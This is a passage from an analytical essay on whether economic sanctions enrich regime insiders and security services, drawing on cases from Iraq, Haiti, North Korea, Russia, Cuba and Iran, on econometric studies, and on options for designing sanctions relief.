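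The government may still have gained power over ordinary Iraqis, who lost savings and wages and came to rely on its rations. It began rationing food soon after the sanctions started, and the Oil-for-Food program later paid for much of what it distributed. According to the Independent Inquiry Committee's *Iraq Oil-for-Food Programme*, the program reversed a serious and worsening food crisis. In central and southern Iraq, the program worked through Saddam's ministries, so officials had a list of households and a benefit they could withdraw. Private food importers lost much of their role.

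UN agencies did most of the buying and distribution in the three northern governorates. The committee found no evidence that the regime collected kickbacks on those purchases. Iraqi officials took no part in negotiating most of the contracts, so they had little opportunity to demand payment.

The security services received some of the goods. Iraqi officials told the committee that civilian ministries had bought supplies for the defence ministry, the intelligence service and the weapons industry, none of which could legally take part in the program. Trucks were the most common item, and the agriculture ministry bought many of them. The inquiry did not put a total value on these purchases. The security services seem to have depended on a trade that Saddam and his ministers controlled, whereas Iran's Guards sell oil themselves.

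### Haiti's officers at the Dominican border

In Haiti, the army controlled both the government and the border. After army officers overthrew President Jean-Bertrand Aristide in September 1991, the Organization of American States called for a trade embargo the next month, and the UN reinforced it in 1993. Fuel came overland from the Dominican Republic, and Haitian soldiers at the border could sell it themselves or charge others to bring it in.

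Haiti's army had only about 7,000 men and included the police, so an officer had no rival service to pay or fear, unlike a smuggler in Belgrade. Oil companies that had supplied the country by tanker lost business to traders who brought fuel overland, and Haitian dealers without military protection had to buy it.

Some officers probably gained in absolute terms, at least while enforcement was weak, because they had no large legal fuel business to lose and almost any profit from smuggled fuel was new income. Nobody has reliable accounts of how much they made after Dominican suppliers took their share. The army as a whole, however, lost American aid and had to live in a collapsing economy.

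After American troops restored Aristide to power, he disbanded Haiti's army in 1995, and its officers lost the border posts and uniforms on which their fuel trade depended. In Serbia, by contrast, the Special Operations Unit kept its weapons and commanders after Milošević fell. Former Haitian soldiers joined the revolt that drove Aristide from office in 2004, but they may have rebelled because they had lost their jobs, rather than for reasons connected with smuggling.

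### North Korea's trading companies and hackers

The United States has restricted trade with North Korea since the Korean War. The Security Council added sanctions after the country's first nuclear test in 2006 and kept tightening them until December 2017, according to Ryder, Ham and Park in *The Effect of Sanctions on the DPRK*. The state had long controlled foreign trade, so officials could handle imports without sanctions first driving private importers out of business.

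North Korea's state trading companies buy and sell abroad on behalf of the ruling party, the army and other parts of the state. The American researchers John Park and Jim Walsh spent three years interviewing defectors who had worked for these companies. Presenting the results in the Brookings Institution's *Stopping North Korea, Inc* (2016), they argued that sanctions had in some ways made the companies better at procurement. As the risks rose, the companies paid higher commissions, which attracted more capable Chinese middlemen.

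Park also pointed out in the Asia Society's *How North Korea Is 'Evolving' to Dodge Sanctions* that wreckage from North Korean rockets contained many Western components, and he named private Chinese companies as a major reason.

Better procurement increases capability but may reduce income, since the commissions went to the Chinese middlemen. The study also relied on a small group of defectors, as Daily NK's *Financial Sanctions Spurring NK Sophistication* noted of Park's earlier work. It was published before the UN banned North Korea's exports of coal, seafood and textiles in 2017. By South Korean estimates, the country's exports then fell from about $2.8 billion in 2016 to under $300 million in 2018, so better middlemen had not protected the companies from a ban on the goods they sold.

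Private traders also ran some of the trade. Japan Up Close (2017) describes a shadow economy that grew, sometimes with the regime's approval and sometimes despite crackdowns, until it began to weaken the state's control. Some private traders therefore gained power relative to the officials who were supposed to supervise them.

Cybertheft has since become a large source of foreign currency. The main evidence comes from governments hostile to North Korea. A UN panel of experts monitored the sanctions until April 2024, when its mandate ended after a Russian veto (Security Council Report's *May 2026 Monthly Forecast*, 2026). Eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, then formed the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to replace it. North Korea calls the team illegal (Daily Maverick's *North Korea condemns multilateral sanction monitoring activity, KCNA says*). 38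 North's *Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) describes the team's October 2025 report as one of the most comprehensive accounts of the subject and says it draws on government submissions, private intelligence and open sources.

The team found that North Korean hackers stole at least $1.65 billion between January and September 2025, according to The Star's *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN sanctions* (2025). Of this, $1.4 billion came from a single theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. The US State Department added $400 million for the following three months, bringing the year's total to over $2 billion (Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026)). Without the Bybit theft, the total would have been about $650 million, so this income can change sharply from year to year.

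North Korea also earns money from programmers who work for foreign companies, often under false identities. Most of those sent abroad went to China, and others to Russia, Southeast Asia and Africa, according to The Express Tribune's *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN curbs* (2025). A 2026 government statement published by IC3, the FBI's centre for reporting internet crime, says the programmers send their salaries to the North Korean agencies that employ them. Several of those agencies belong to the military or the weapons industry, and the main hacking units belong to the Reconnaissance General Bureau, the military's foreign intelligence service.

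The bureau's gain is almost certainly absolute, because it had no comparable income before. It is less clear that sanctions caused the gain. Stealing $1.4 billion would be profitable for any government that expected no punishment, whether or not it could export coal. Sanctions probably made the hackers more valuable to Kim Jong Un, North Korea's ruler, by closing off his other sources of foreign currency. But sanctions also hurt army units whose trading companies had exported coal, so money may have moved from one security institution to another.

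## Do the same effects appear in Russia and in studies of many countries?

In 2014 the United States and the European Union began to sanction some large Russian companies and not others. Large Russian companies have to file their accounts with the state, so economists can compare the two groups, but they disagree about which did better.

### Losses among sanctioned firms

Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014 and backed an armed revolt in eastern Ukraine. Western governments responded with blocking sanctions on some Russian people and companies, which froze their assets and banned dealings with them. Many of the largest companies faced only milder sectoral sanctions, which restricted their borrowing and the technology they could buy.

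Ahn and Ludema (2017), in *The Sword and the Shield*, identified 584 companies that were under these sanctions or had links to sanctioned businesspeople. They found 545 of them in a database of company accounts, along with about 2,400 subsidiaries, and compared these with almost 78,000 other companies in the same countries and industries between 2012 and 2016. They estimated this equation:

ln(y_it) = α_i + λ_cst + β × d_it + ε_it

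Here y_it is the revenue, assets or staff of firm i in year t, and α_i is the firm's usual level. λ_cst is the effect of anything that happened to the firm's whole industry in its country that year, such as the fall in the oil price. d_it equals 1 once the firm is under sanctions and 0 before, and ε_it is everything else. β is therefore the change at a sanctioned firm beyond the change at its peers.

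For revenue, β was −0.30. The equation uses logarithms, so a sanctioned firm ended up with e^−0.30, or 74 per cent, of the revenue it would have had if it had kept pace with its peers. Relative to its peers, its assets fell by about half and its staff by about a third. The estimates do not show whether sanctioned firms shrank in absolute terms, because a firm whose revenue grew from 100 to 110 while its peers' grew from 100 to 149 would also count as losing 26 per cent.

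The Russian government protected some of its companies. To find out which, Ahn and Ludema combined three official lists: companies important to national security, companies with a large effect on output and jobs, and major financial institutions. This gave them 374 "strategic" firms, of which 40 were under sanctions. Converted from logarithms, their estimates are:

| Change compared with unsanctioned peers | Strategic firms | Other sanctioned firms |
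|---|---|---|
| Revenue | −1% | −27% |
| Assets | −32% | −51% |
| Staff | −20% | −35% |

Strategic firms lost almost no revenue, though they still lost assets and staff. State ownership did not explain the difference. But the strategic group is small, and the gap in staff could be due to chance.

Ahn and Ludema explain the pattern with a model in which the government buys some of each firm's output. If the government needs that output badly enough, it can credibly threaten to nationalise the firm. The threat lets it take all of the firm's profit in good years, but it must also cover the firm's losses, because otherwise production would stop. Sanctions on such a firm therefore cost the state money and leave the owner about as well off as before.

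In this model, a shielded owner receives no windfall, but actual favours may have been more generous. In April 2014, about a month after the United States sanctioned Bank Rossiya, the Russian government gave the bank the sole contract to service the country's $36 billion wholesale electricity market. The bank would have earned only its fees from this market, but it did not have to compete for them.

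The study also compares types of sanctions. Firms linked to a sanctioned individual lost the most. Firms that Western governments had blocked by name, many of them arms makers, did not lose significantly more revenue, assets or staff than their peers. Western companies may have stopped dealing with the whole arms industry, hurting sanctioned and unsanctioned arms makers alike. Or arms makers may have suffered little because their main customer was the Russian state. The comparison cannot tell these explanations apart, so it is unclear how much sanctions hurt arms makers, the firms closest to Russia's security institutions.

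Estimates of what the shielding cost vary widely. Ahn and Ludema wrote that it took at least $13 billion to make up the strategic firms' lost revenue. Ahn (2022), in a talk also called *The Sword and the Shield*, said that without shielding these firms would have lost another $77 billion. Adding this to the other losses, he put the total cost of the sanctions at 7.5 per cent of Russia's 2013 GDP. Ahn worked at the US State Department, which helped choose the targets, and a large hidden cost makes the policy look more effective.

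### Gains among sanctioned firms

In *Sanctions and Misallocation. How Sanctioned Firms Won and Russia Lost*, Nigmatulina (2023) found the opposite for the average sanctioned firm. She used accounts from about 600,000 Russian companies a year from 2012 to 2020, and identified 2,857 companies that the United States had sanctioned directly or through their owners. Just over half of these sanctioned companies had usable data.

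She also compared each firm with its own past and with other firms in its industry. Because the sanctioned companies were much bigger than average, she let larger firms follow a different trend from smaller ones. After sanctions, the sanctioned firms' capital (buildings, machinery and similar assets) grew by 31 per cent relative to that of unsanctioned firms. Their revenue, profits and spending on labour rose too.

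The size of the gain is less certain than its direction. The abstract of the same draft puts the gain at 38 per cent. Nigmatulina's 2022 discussion paper reports gains of 35 per cent in capital and 21 per cent in revenue. An earlier draft by Nigmatulina put the gain in capital at 16.3 per cent for firms whose inputs were under sanctions.

State support seems to account for much of the growth. Government contracts and total credit increased at both private and state-owned firms after sanctions, and subsidies increased at state-owned ones. The government also nationalised a bank, Promsvyazbank, and used it to compensate the defence industry for losses from sanctions. Banks may also have had commercial reasons to prefer sanctioned customers, but Nigmatulina thinks this is less likely because the state dominates Russian banking.

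The support made the economy less productive because the sanctioned firms already had more capital than they were using well. Suppose another 1 million roubles of machinery would add 100,000 roubles a year to output at a sanctioned firm and 150,000 at an unsanctioned one. If the state directs the machinery to the sanctioned firm, that firm grows, but the country produces 50,000 roubles a year less than it could have.

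Nigmatulina estimated that the whole episode lowered Russia's productivity by 0.33 per cent, or by up to 1 per cent in the version her abstract reports. Both figures are small for six years of sanctions, but they cover only the loss from misallocated capital and leave out any trade or foreign investment that Russia lost in other ways.

### How both studies can be right

The two studies measured different groups of firms. Nigmatulina argues that Ahn and Ludema found losses because they mixed Russian companies with foreign companies that belonged to sanctioned Russians. Ahn says their sample covered 77 countries and only three-quarters of it was in Russia. A sanctioned billionaire's holding company in Cyprus might be frozen while his factory in the Urals expanded with state loans. Ahn and Ludema would count both companies, while Nigmatulina would count only the factory.

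The two studies also cover different periods. Ahn and Ludema's data end in 2016, when many firms had been under sanctions for two years or less. A firm may lose its foreign loans at once but wait several years for state contracts to replace them. Nigmatulina's data run to 2020 and include later rounds of sanctions, when the government had more practice at compensating the targets.

Firm size is a less likely explanation. When Ahn and Ludema matched each sanctioned firm with an unsanctioned one of similar size, they still found large losses. Nobody seems to have run both methods on the same firms for the same years, so one of the results may be wrong.

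Even if Nigmatulina is right, the average sanctioned firm may have gained only relative to other firms. Large companies that could no longer borrow abroad turned to Russian banks, which then had less to lend to everyone else. All firms could have shrunk as a result, with the sanctioned ones shrinking least. This would be the opposite of the pattern on the Tehran stock exchange, where companies connected to the Guards and Setad seem to have suffered more from sanctions than other listed companies.

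Neither study measures effects on the security services separately. The targets included oil companies, banks, arms makers and the private businesses of President Vladimir Putin's friends, so a gain for the average target is better evidence about regime insiders than about soldiers or secret police.

After Russia invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022, Western governments added broad bans on exports to Russia. It was harder to shield firms from these bans, because loans and contracts can't replace machine tools that nobody in Russia makes. Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues (2025) found in *Trade Sanctions* that Russia's imports of the banned products fell by 27 per cent through 2023, even though traders rerouted some of them through third countries. Russian firms that had relied on these imports produced 14 per cent less, and output fell by similar amounts at firms in the military supply chain.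 The affected firms also sold less to the government, which suggests that the state did not use its own purchases to make up their losses.

### Who received the seized and abandoned companies

Hundreds of Western companies left Russia after the invasion, and the government set the terms on which they could sell. From October 2024 it required a discount of at least 60 per cent on the appraised value, plus a payment to the state of 35 per cent of that value. A factory appraised at 100 could therefore sell for at most 40, and the treasury would receive 35. At that maximum price, the Western owner would keep 5 if the payment to the state came out of the sale price. The buyer would gain 60 if the factory was still worth its appraised value without its Western suppliers.

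The state also put some Western businesses under its own managers. The Ukrainian news site h.ua, in *Росія конфіскує приватні активи* (2026), lists Nestlé, Auchan and the American packaging company Aptar among those whose Russian assets came under state control. It reports that Aptar's assets went to a company run by a nephew of Ramzan Kadyrov. Kadyrov rules Chechnya and has armed units that answer to him personally, so he comes closer than most beneficiaries to the definition of a security institution.

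Seizures from Russian owners may be larger by value. Prosecutors sue an owner for corruption, for links to foreigners in a strategic industry or for extremism, and a court transfers the company to the state. In June 2026 the Interior Ministry announced that the state had taken assets worth 550 billion roubles ($7.6 billion) linked to the jailed farming billionaire Vadim Moshkovich. The Moscow Times' *Russia Confiscates $7.6Bln in Assets in Largest Nationalization Yet* (2026) describes this as apparently the largest seizure of the recent wave.

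Estimates of how much property the Russian state has seized differ widely. Russia's prosecutor general, Alexander Gutsan, said that his office's lawsuits transferred property worth more than 4 trillion roubles to the state in 2025, compared with his predecessor's figure of 2.4 trillion for 2024. Ukraine's foreign intelligence service put the 2025 total at 3.1 trillion, according to UNN's *In 2025, Russia nationalized private assets worth over 3 trillion rubles*. It said this was 4.5 times the 2024 total, which would then be only about 0.7 trillion. Prosecutors have a reason to exaggerate what they recovered, and their figures may also include land and buildings that the Ukrainian count leaves out.

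Seizures may have slowed since. Kommersant's *Активы пошли другим путем* (2026) cites a law firm's estimate that they totalled 980 billion roubles in the first eight months of 2026, about half the total for the same months of 2025. In late July Gutsan dismissed the official who had led the campaign, according to The Moscow Times' *Prosecutor General Ousts Official Overseeing Wartime Corporate Asset Seizures* (2026).

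The most specific evidence on who benefited comes from the exile newspaper *Novaya Gazeta Europe*. It found that at least 11 nationalised companies had come under the control of organisations close to Arkady Rotenberg, a billionaire friend of Putin's, according to Sega's *Русия национализира над 800 компании*. Ten others had new directors with ties to Dmitry Patrushev, whose father Nikolai once ran the FSB, Russia's main domestic security service.

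That is a small part of the 805 companies that the state property agency said it had taken over, although *Novaya Gazeta Europe* looked at the largest. Dmitry Patrushev is the deputy prime minister responsible for farming, and several of the biggest seized companies produce food or wine, so the appointments may owe as much to his own job as to his father's. Directors also do not necessarily receive their companies' profits.

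h.ua reports that more than 90 per cent of seized assets go to state corporations or to Putin's old friends. This combines two very different outcomes. An asset that goes to a civilian state company enriches no insider directly. One that goes to Rostec, the state corporation that makes much of Russia's weaponry, strengthens the arms industry. And a friend of Putin's who pays the full price at auction gains little. The head of the property agency said that 90 per cent of the income from the 805 companies would go to the budget, which, if true, leaves much less for private buyers.

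Many rich Russians kept their fortunes. Naked Capitalism's *Who Benefits from Russia’s War in Ukraine* (2025) notes that *Forbes* counted 123 Russian billionaires in December 2021 and 125 three years later, although about a dozen had given up Russian citizenship in the meantime. But Moshkovich's arrest shows that those fortunes were insecure.

The security services' part in the transfers is hard to establish from this evidence. Prosecutors brought the lawsuits, police announced at least one large seizure, and some of the beneficiaries had family ties to security chiefs. None of the reports shows the FSB or the army acquiring a business empire like that of Iran's Guards.

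Sanctions are also only one reason for the transfers. They drove out some Western companies, while others left because of the war or pressure from customers at home. 24tv.ua's *Новий тренд* attributes the faster pace of seizures from Russian owners to a shortage of state revenue, which it blames on both sanctions and a slowing economy. A government at war might have wanted its critics' factories even without sanctions.

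### Repression and black markets across many countries

Studies of many countries can show whether Russia and Iran are unusual, but no comparable figures exist for the income or authority of security services. The studies instead use indirect measures, such as counts of killings and torture, estimates of the size of black markets, or records of when leaders fell. A weak secret police may torture more people than a strong one that everybody already fears, and a growing black market may enrich street traders or rebels instead of officers.

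*Sanctions and Imports of Essential Goods* (Rodríguez, 2022) summarised 32 published estimates of how sanctions affect life in the target country, including people's health, incomes and rights, and 30 of them showed negative effects.

Two of the best-known studies concern repression. Wood (2008) used statistical models to relate sanctions to state violence in a large group of countries from 1976 to 2001. According to Rodríguez's summary, the most severe UN sanctions raised the probability of repression from 5 to 25 per cent, and the most severe American ones raised it to 16 per cent. Peksen (2009) found that disappearances, killings, torture and political imprisonment all became worse under sanctions in data for 1981–2000, and worse still when the sanctions were extensive or multilateral.

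Targeted sanctions do not clearly avoid the problem. Lucena and Apolinário (2016), whom Rodríguez also summarises, found that protection from killing and torture was 1.7 times more likely to deteriorate under targeted sanctions than without sanctions. They found no difference between targeted and conventional sanctions.

Early and Peksen (2019) found that sanctions enlarge shadow economies, meaning business that people hide from the state. Economists cannot observe this activity directly, so they estimate its size from signs such as the use of cash. The estimates do not separate smuggling by military officers from ordinary workers' unreported wages, and both may increase when legal trade collapses.

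Income also becomes less equal under sanctions. Afesorgbor and Mahadevan (2016), as cited by Rodríguez, estimated that an episode of sanctions raises the Gini index of inequality by 1.7 points and that each further year adds 0.3 points. This is consistent with insiders gaining relative to everyone else, but the data do not identify the people at the top.

### Leaders who lose office

Marinov (2005) found that sanctioned leaders were more likely to lose office, which suggests that sanctions do not strengthen every regime they hit. He followed leaders in 136 countries over the second half of the twentieth century and compared each country's years under economic pressure with its other years, so that lasting differences between countries would not distort the result. Pressure raised a leader's risk of losing office in a given year by roughly a quarter, for example from 10 per cent to about 12.5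 per cent.

A leader can fall without his security services becoming weaker. If generals overthrow a president because sanctions have emptied the treasury, the army gains power. In Marinov's data, such a coup counts as destabilisation, just as an election defeat does.

Escribà-Folch and Wright (2010) compared types of dictatorship using data for 1960 to 1997. Sanctions made personalist dictators more likely to fall, sometimes to a coup, but had little effect on the survival of leaders in single-party and military regimes. One likely reason is that a personalist dictator depends more on foreign money to pay his supporters and has no institution to hold them together when the money runs out.

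Escribà-Folch (2012) then looked at how dictators respond, using data on government spending for 1970–2000 and on repression for 1976–2001. Personalist rulers increased repression more than other dictators did, even as they cut spending, while military regimes spent more on their soldiers. Repression and spending on the security services therefore don't always rise together. A personalist ruler may ask more of his police while paying them less, and a junta may pay its soldiers more without a matching rise in repression.

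### Why sanctioned countries were already different

Governments often sanction regimes that already jail or kill their opponents, or seem about to, so sanctioned countries would be more repressive than others even if sanctions had no effect.

Suppose that 20 of 100 governments are planning a crackdown. Each of these has a 50 per cent chance of carrying it out, and each of the other 80 has a 10 per cent chance of turning violent for some other reason. Foreign governments notice the warning signs and sanction 12 of the governments planning a crackdown and 8 of the others. On average, 6.8 of the 20 sanctioned governments will turn violent, or 34 per cent, compared with 11.2 of the 80 unsanctioned governments, or 14 per cent. Sanctions appear to more than double the risk of violence, although they have no effect in this example.

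Researchers can reduce this bias by taking past repression into account, but that does not help if foreign diplomats react to plans that have not yet shown up in the data. Gutmann, Neuenkirch and Neumeier (2020), in *Precision-guided or Blunt?*, dealt with the problem by modelling the choice of targets together with the effect of sanctions. In simplified form, their approach uses two equations:

S_it = 1 if γZ_it + u_it > 0, and 0 otherwise

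R_it = βS_it + δX_it + e_it

The first equation predicts whether the United States sanctions country i in year t (S_it), using observable influences Z_it. The second predicts how well the country protects rights (R_it), using the sanctions and other influences X_it. The terms u_it and e_it contain unobserved influences, such as a planned crackdown. If a hidden plan makes sanctions more likely and rights worse, u and e will be correlated. An ordinary regression treats them as uncorrelated and counts the plan's damage as an effect of sanctions. The joint model estimates the correlation and removes the resulting bias from β.

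With this correction, Gutmann, Neuenkirch and Neumeier no longer found that American sanctions harmed economic rights, political and civil rights, or basic rights such as freedom from torture. They also found that women's rights improved. Earlier studies had probably treated some of the harm to rights that led to sanctions as an effect of them.

The correction depends on assumptions that are hard to check. It works best if something in Z affects Washington's decision to impose sanctions but has no other effect on rights. A country's closeness to the United States in foreign policy might meet this condition, but American allies may also receive aid or police training that affects how they treat prisoners. Findings have also varied within the same research group. Rodríguez lists a 2018 paper by Gutmann and colleagues that associated American sanctions with worse political rights but better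 rights for women.

The 2020 study covers only American sanctions, so its results do not count against all of the earlier findings. Wood's largest estimate, the rise in the probability of repression from 5 to 25 per cent, was for United Nations sanctions.

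## Can sanctions be lifted or designed so that insiders do not profit?

Lifting sanctions may not take back any money or power that a regime's insiders gained from them. *Iranian Guards' business empire to win big if U.S. sanctions lifted* (Hafezi and McDowall, 2026), a Reuters report republished by Ynetnews, cites four senior Iranians in June 2026, just after Tehran and Washington had agreed their interim deal. They thought the Guards were uniquely placed to capture a large part of any sanctions relief. Iranian law requires foreign investors to take local partners, and the Guards have links to so many companies that newcomers to the most lucrative industries would find them hard to avoid. A full settlement could also have opened a $300 billion reconstruction fund.

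The same sources expected the Guards to do well if the talks failed, because they could live off the interim oil waivers and their smuggling networks. One added that "maximum pressure" had made evasion harder and the networks more expensive to run. These are forecasts by unnamed officials, who gave no figures.

If the forecasts are right, who profits depends more on the Guards' position than on the sanctions. Suppose the Guards win 40 per cent of all large contracts with or without sanctions, because their share depends on what they own and whom they know. They would get $4 billion if sanctions held the total at $10 billion, and $8 billion if relief doubled it.

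Earlier sanctions may still have helped them reach 40 per cent. A contractor that gained engineers and political friends while foreign firms were away keeps them when those firms return, much as Serbia's gangsters and secret policemen went on working together after the embargo. So if a contractor keeps its share after sanctions are lifted, we can infer little from that about how it gained the share.

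### Cuba's army during the American opening

Cuba's armed forces own GAESA, a conglomerate with hotels, shops and port businesses. It grew from the 1990s, when Soviet aid had ended and Cuba turned to tourism. The American embargo was already three decades old, so it alone cannot explain why GAESA grew when it did.

In December 2014 Presidents Barack Obama and Raúl Castro announced they would restore relations. Washington eased limits on travel and payments, though Congress kept the embargo in law. In 2016 the American hotel company Starwood began managing a Havana hotel owned by Gaviota, GAESA's tourism arm. The same year the Cuban government gave GAESA the hotels, restaurants and shops of Habaguanex, which had belonged to the office of Havana's city historian. Castro had been defence minister for almost fifty years, and his former son-in-law ran GAESA. Patronage explains that transfer better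 than foreign pressure, which was easing at the time.

Private Cubans gained from the opening too. Airbnb began listing Cuban homes in 2015, and American visitors rented rooms from families and ate in private restaurants. GAESA publishes no accounts, so nobody can say whether its share of the tourist trade rose or fell. In 2017 President Trump barred Americans from dealing directly with GAESA's companies. His later travel restrictions also took customers from private landlords, while Gaviota kept building hotels. The episode fits the idea that a well-placed army gains when sanctions are eased and survives when they are tightened, but the easing was partial and lasted less than three years.

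### The Guards under relief, 2016–18

Sanctions relief for Iran under the 2015 nuclear deal took effect in January 2016. Thomas Erdbrink argued in the *New York Times* that sanctions had raised the Revolutionary Guards' relative power by weakening private firms, and that President Rouhani was using the years of relief to restrain the Guards. In *Did Iran Sanctions Embolden the Revolutionary Guard?*, Reiss (2017) replies that Rouhani increased the Guards' budget by 145 per cent once the deal brought in cash, though she gives neither the years she compared nor an adjustment for inflation.

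Both could be right. Lifting sanctions would raise the state's income and, with it, military spending, so the Guards could receive more public money even while ministers tried to push them out of commercial activity.

Some foreign investors had Iranian partners other than the Guards. In July 2017 Total signed a contract for part of South Pars, the gas field where Khatam al-Anbiya had earlier replaced foreign firms. Its partners were a Chinese state company and Petropars, a subsidiary of Iran's national oil company. But private Iranian firms won little. Reuters counted nearly 110 agreements with foreigners between the nuclear deal and January 2017, worth at least $80 billion in total, and state-controlled bodies were the Iranian party in about 90 of them. Total withdrew in 2018 when American sanctions returned, so its contract provides no evidence on whether foreign competition would have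 shrunk the Guards' business.

### What became of the June 2026 deal

The interim deal did little to keep relief away from insiders. Iran could export oil as soon as it signed, and the waivers also covered banking, transport and insurance, according to i24NEWS's *Trump-Iran deal grants Tehran immediate oil sales relief* (2026). The licence the US Treasury issued on 21 June even covered oil from some sanctioned producers and let buyers pay them in dollars, according to National Law Review's *OFAC Rescinds Iranian Sanctions Relaxation Following Renewed Conflict* (2026).

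Washington revoked the licence on 7 July because of attacks on tankers. The attacks came less than three weeks after Hafezi and McDowall reported that the Guards had signalled support for the deal. Daniel Tannebaum, a former Treasury official, told CBS News that China and India, as buyers, had benefited most from the waiver.

In November, Egypt's foreign minister called the memorandum the basis for a new agreement, according to The National's *US and Iran could still reach deal, says Egyptian Foreign Minister* (2026). But on 1 December Trump said he was not looking for an agreement "in any way, shape or form", as IBTimes UK's *'Nobody Else Can Export Oil Either'* reports.

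### Do insiders want sanctions to last?

Alemzadeh (2024), in *IRGC and Terrorism-Related Sanctions*, suggests that some insiders profit from sanctions. Money from smuggled oil is unlikely to reach Iran's treasury, where officials would have to account for it, so well-placed insiders can keep part of it. She thinks this may be why many hardliners, including senior Revolutionary Guards, have opposed or sabotaged attempts to revive the nuclear deal. They also had ideological reasons to oppose it, and her evidence does not separate the two motives.

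But Iran has also bargained for relief on the Guards' behalf. In the 2022 talks it first demanded that Washington stop designating them as terrorists, then dropped this and asked for changes that would let their civilian businesses trade. Shares in the Guards' listed companies had also risen on news of sanctions relief. Members of the Guards may disagree about relief, because a manager who needs imported cranes could gain from it while an officer who sells oil through a front company could lose business.

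Jalilvand argues that the Guards would gain from a limited deal that released frozen funds and let Iran export more oil, but would struggle to keep their dominant position if a broader deal opened the economy and brought in foreign companies.

Suppose a Guards contractor makes a profit of $30 million a year under sanctions. A limited deal would let it buy better equipment and raise its profit to $40 million. A broad opening would let foreign builders bid for the same projects, and its profit would fall to $20 million. The contractor therefore prefers a limited deal to sanctions, and sanctions to a broad opening. But if a blockade cut its profit to $5 million, it would prefer even a broad opening to the blockade.

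Jalilvand offers no figures for the effects of competition, and the Guards could use their political power to keep competitors out. His argument is still the most useful account of what the Guards want, because it explains how they could support an interim deal but resist a wider one. The tanker attacks do not settle whether he is right, because the Guards may have been defending their control of the Strait of Hormuz, where Iran hopes to charge ships for passage, without intending to end the waiver.

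### Naming people and firms

Sanctioning an insider by name blocks his foreign contracts and bank accounts without closing the whole country's trade. It should therefore let insiders profit less from scarcity than an embargo would, provided that lawful traders can replace him. The share prices of Setad's companies give some evidence that these sanctions hurt their targets. A government can reduce the harm by compensating favored insiders, as Russia did.

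A sanctioned company can also trade through other front companies. Tulsa Today's *Iranian Regime Insiders Sanctioned* (2026), which reproduces a Treasury statement, describes Sepehr Energy Jahan Nama Pars as a sanctioned front company that sells oil for Iran's armed forces. Another front company, Xin Rui Jin Trad, brokered and received shipments on Sepehr's behalf for small Chinese refineries.

Reuters' *Iran’s military agencies are slipping hardware past the US blockade* (2026) found the same problem on a larger scale. Its reporters used bank records, corporate filings and shipping data to identify more than 5,000 military agencies that share the defence ministry's address in Tehran and are named "MOD" followed by a number. Officials set up most of them in 2013. One agency, MOD 346428, imported large quantities of rocket propellant, explosives, weapons parts and heavy trucks between January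 2025 and June 2026.

Reuters found no sign that any Western government had put any of the numbered agencies on a sanctions list. The ministry has long been on the US list, so dealing with its agencies may already be illegal. But a clerk who checks "MOD 346428" against a list of names would find no match. Adding names does ordinary Iranians little harm, but investigators may need months to trace a company that an official can replace in a day.

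### Terrorist designation

The United States designated the Guards as a foreign terrorist organisation in 2019, and the European Union followed in February 2026. The American designation lets prosecutors charge people who knowingly do business with the Guards. This makes it harder for Guards companies to become partners of returning foreign firms, the route to profit that the Iranian officials described in June.

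Alemzadeh finds that the designation missed its stated target, the Guards' support for armed groups abroad. The Guards mostly sent those groups advisers, engineering skills and low-paid fighters, and sanctions on formal trade do little to stop these. The designation did hurt the Guards' businesses at home, which largely depended on legal foreign trade. She concludes that individual Guards may profit from evasion, but the organisation as a whole does not necessarily profit. Her study is qualitative and does not measure those profits or losses.

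The designation also harms companies that have no wish to deal with the Guards. Suppose a bank earns $10,000 a year from each of 100 Iranian customers, or $1 million in all. If it thinks it has a 1 per cent chance each year of a $500 million penalty because one of them is secretly a Guards company, its expected loss is $5 million a year. It will close all 100 accounts, though at least 99 are probably lawful. Actual penalties can be larger. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to pay almost $9 billion for handling payments that broke American sanctions on Sudan, Iran and Cuba.

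Jalilvand reports that banks often dropped Iranian customers because they could not establish who owned which businesses, and he expects this problem to worsen as the Guards' businesses spread. Private traders can therefore remain without a bank even after officials lift sanctions. The Guards have their own payment channels, so if banks refuse to handle the trade, broad sanctions relief may benefit them much as a limited deal would.

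Even an explicit waiver may not reassure companies. Jeremy Paner, a former Treasury investigator, told Reuters that American firms buying oil under the June licence still faced legal risk because of the Guards' role in the industry. A 2016 law lets victims of terrorism sue companies that have aided groups accused of it.

### Escrow accounts and supervised trade

Under an escrow arrangement, such as Iraq's Oil-for-Food program, a supervisor holds a country's oil income and releases it only for approved goods. If the supervision works, it stops officials from diverting this income, and being able to export oil legally reduces the demand for smuggling.

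Iraq's experience under the UN Oil-for-Food program provides the best evidence. The regime's kickbacks and surcharges came to less than 3 per cent of the roughly $64 billion of oil it sold through the program, and the Volcker committee found no sign of kickbacks to the regime where UN agencies bought the goods. Who signs the contracts seems to matter as much as holding the oil revenue in a UN-controlled account.

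However, Iraq earned far more by selling oil outside the program. Escrow gives a government a reason to do this, because money it can spend freely is worth more to it than money it can spend only on approved goods. Iran had a similar incentive from 2013, when American law pressed Iran's customers to hold oil payments in restricted local accounts. Reiss puts the frozen assets of that period at $100 billion. At about the same time, Tehran began giving the Guards oil to sell for themselves.

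Supervised imports can also free government money for other uses. If a government spends $2 billion of its own on food and an escrow account starts paying instead, the government can give that $2 billion to its soldiers. If the state distributes the goods, it may also gain power over households. A supervisor could limit this by buying from private firms or distributing the food itself, but the target government has to agree. Iraq rejected the UN's first offers, and its people waited more than five years for the program to begin.

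The licence that replaced the June oil waiver similarly required any payment due to a sanctioned seller to go into a blocked, interest-bearing account in the United States, according to Mondaq's *In Response To Renewed Shipping Attacks, OFAC Revokes Iran General License X* (2026). It covered only a ten-day wind-down and provided no way to spend the money on approved goods, so it offers little evidence of how supervised trade with Iran would work.

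### Exemptions for private traders

An exemption can reduce scarcity rents by lowering the costs of the insiders' competitors. In the earlier example of the border officer, a private trader spends $60 to get a $100 machine part past the embargo, while the officer spends $30. If an exemption cuts the trader's extra costs to $20, competition should push the price down towards $120. At that price the officer, whose total cost is $130, can no longer smuggle at a profit.

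Exempting some trade from sanctions may not stop insiders from profiting. An officer may seize a trader's exempt goods or set up an exempt company in his cousin's name. Traders also need banks to process their payments. American sanctions on Iran have long exempted most food and medicine, but foreign banks have often refused payments for them, which leaves the advantage with importers who can obtain foreign currency from the state.

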